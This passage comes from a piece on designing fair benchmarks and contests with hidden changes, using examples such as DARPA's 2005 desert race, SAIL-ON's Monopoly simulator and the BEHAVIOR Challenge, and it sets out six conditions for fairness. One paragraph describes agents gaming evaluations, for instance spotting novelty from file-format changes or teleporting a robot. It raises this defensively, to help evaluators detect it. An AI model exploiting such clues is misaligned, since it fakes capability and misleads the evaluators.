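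LIBERO-PRO's task test was faulty because it paired old instructions with new goals. The test could also have given every model the same mismatched tasks, so comparing agents under identical conditions would not have revealed the fault.

A test can also measure the right ability but be unfair. Suppose a helicopter contest uses winds that closely match those at the intended site, but one team learns the range of winds from a former organiser. The other teams' scores are still meaningful, and the organisers can repair the contest by giving everyone the range and drawing new winds. Sharing the range would not have helped if the winds had been wrong for the site.

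In the power-grid contest, all teams faced the energy mix with 32% renewables, just outside the announced range. But a team that trained only within that range could lose to one that ignored the announcement. Testing beyond the range is still useful, since a real grid's energy mix may fall outside its planners' forecasts. The organisers could have announced that one test mix would lie outside the range, without saying what it was, and reported its score separately.

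Accidental clues cause both problems. For example, a Monopoly simulator might add a new field to its data whenever the evaluators introduce a new kind of building. An agent could then detect the change by comparing the data with a saved copy, without understanding the game. Kejriwal and Thomas say that evaluations like theirs always need some good faith. They expected teams not to exploit such clues and to use only their prior model of the game and what players can observe during it.

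A team that breaks this rule gains an unfair advantage and makes its detection score meaningless. The BEHAVIOR Challenge relies less on trust, because entrants must submit the code that passes observations to their agent, and the organisers inspect it by hand for forbidden information and tricks such as teleporting the robot. Evaluators of hidden changes could also add harmless differences to the data in some trials without changing the game. An agent that reports a novelty in those trials is probably reacting to the file format.

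### Conditions for a fair hidden change

Organisers can keep a change secret and still give entrants a reasonable chance to prepare. Six conditions make this more likely. Some come from published advice or how past contests worked, and others are inferences from the failures described in earlier sections.

The hidden change should lie within the task the organisers have declared. This follows from Whiteson and colleagues' distinction between fitting an agent to its intended environments and overfitting it to the evaluation. DARPA applied much the same idea in 2005. It kept the route secret, but its rules stated that every underpass would be at least 10 feet wide and 9 feet high, so teams could build vehicles that would fit without knowing where the underpasses were. DARPA also chose the course that best represented the conditions US forces faced overseas. A surprise river crossing would have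 been outside the task, because the rules described a ground vehicle.

An agent should be able to perceive the change or cope without perceiving it. This condition as a whole is an inference, but SAIL-ON lets agents use what players can observe, which assumes that the game gives agents enough evidence of the change. In air hockey, the controller corrected most of the arm's altered response, so an agent did not need to identify the cause.

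Suppose instead that a door opens only after the robot has touched a particular one of 400 identical floor tiles, and that the robot has time to touch 100. An orderly search succeeds 25% of the time and a random one 22%, so the score depends almost entirely on luck. If the right tile is a different colour, or the robot hears a click when it gets close, the test can distinguish a robot that investigates from one that doesn't.

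Someone should have shown that the changed task is possible. The results of the grid contest support this rule, although Marot and colleagues do not state it. Some scenarios defeated every agent, and without a reference solution, nobody can say how many of those were possible. In the desert race, DARPA staff followed each robot in a control vehicle, which suggests that a human could drive the course. A stricter check would limit the reference agent to the sensors and computing power that entrants' agents have, since a person may notice things that a robot's cameras miss.

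All entrants should face the same draws, because this makes comparisons more precise. It is also common practice. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, all five finalists run on the same hidden instances. In SAIL-ON, it would mean changing the rules in the same game for every team and, as far as possible, using the same sequence of dice rolls.

Equal preparation time also matters, though this is an inference from the desert race. The 23 vehicles started at five-minute intervals, so the last was due to leave 110 minutes after the first. If all teams had received the route at the same moment, the last would have had almost twice as long as the first to edit it. DARPA's wording suggests that it avoided this by giving each team the route two hours before that team's own start.

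Finally, entrants should have a practice test with the same kinds of change as the final test but different values. Several organisers have provided something similar. Grid entrants had validation scenarios from the same distribution as the final ones, and SAIL-ON teams had the example generator. DARPA's 2005 qualifying event used a 2.5-mile course with features similar to those in the desert, including a narrow gate, a steep slope and a tunnel that blocked satellite navigation signals. Teams knew this course in advance and could attempt it at least three times.

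DARPA reports that results on the qualifying course and in the race were highly correlated, but it gives no figure, and only the 23 best teams went on to the race. A short practice test can also make an agent look far more reliable than it is. Of the 43 teams at the qualifying event, 23 finished at least one run, but only five vehicles completed the 132-mile desert race. If a vehicle has a 90% chance of finishing 2.5 miles and the risk per mile stays the same, its chance of finishing 132 miles is about 0.4%. For a 50% chance of finishing the race, it would need to finish 2.5 miles almost 99% of the time.

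The different values matter because entrants can fit an agent to the final conditions if the practice test repeats them. Air hockey entrants practised in the same modified simulator used for scoring, so Air-HocKIT could tune its training to match that simulator's arm. The organisers could have kept the daily runs and the recordings but drawn new masses, friction and noise from the same ranges for the final. Teams would still have learned how much an arm can vary, but their agents would have had to control an arm the teams had not measured.
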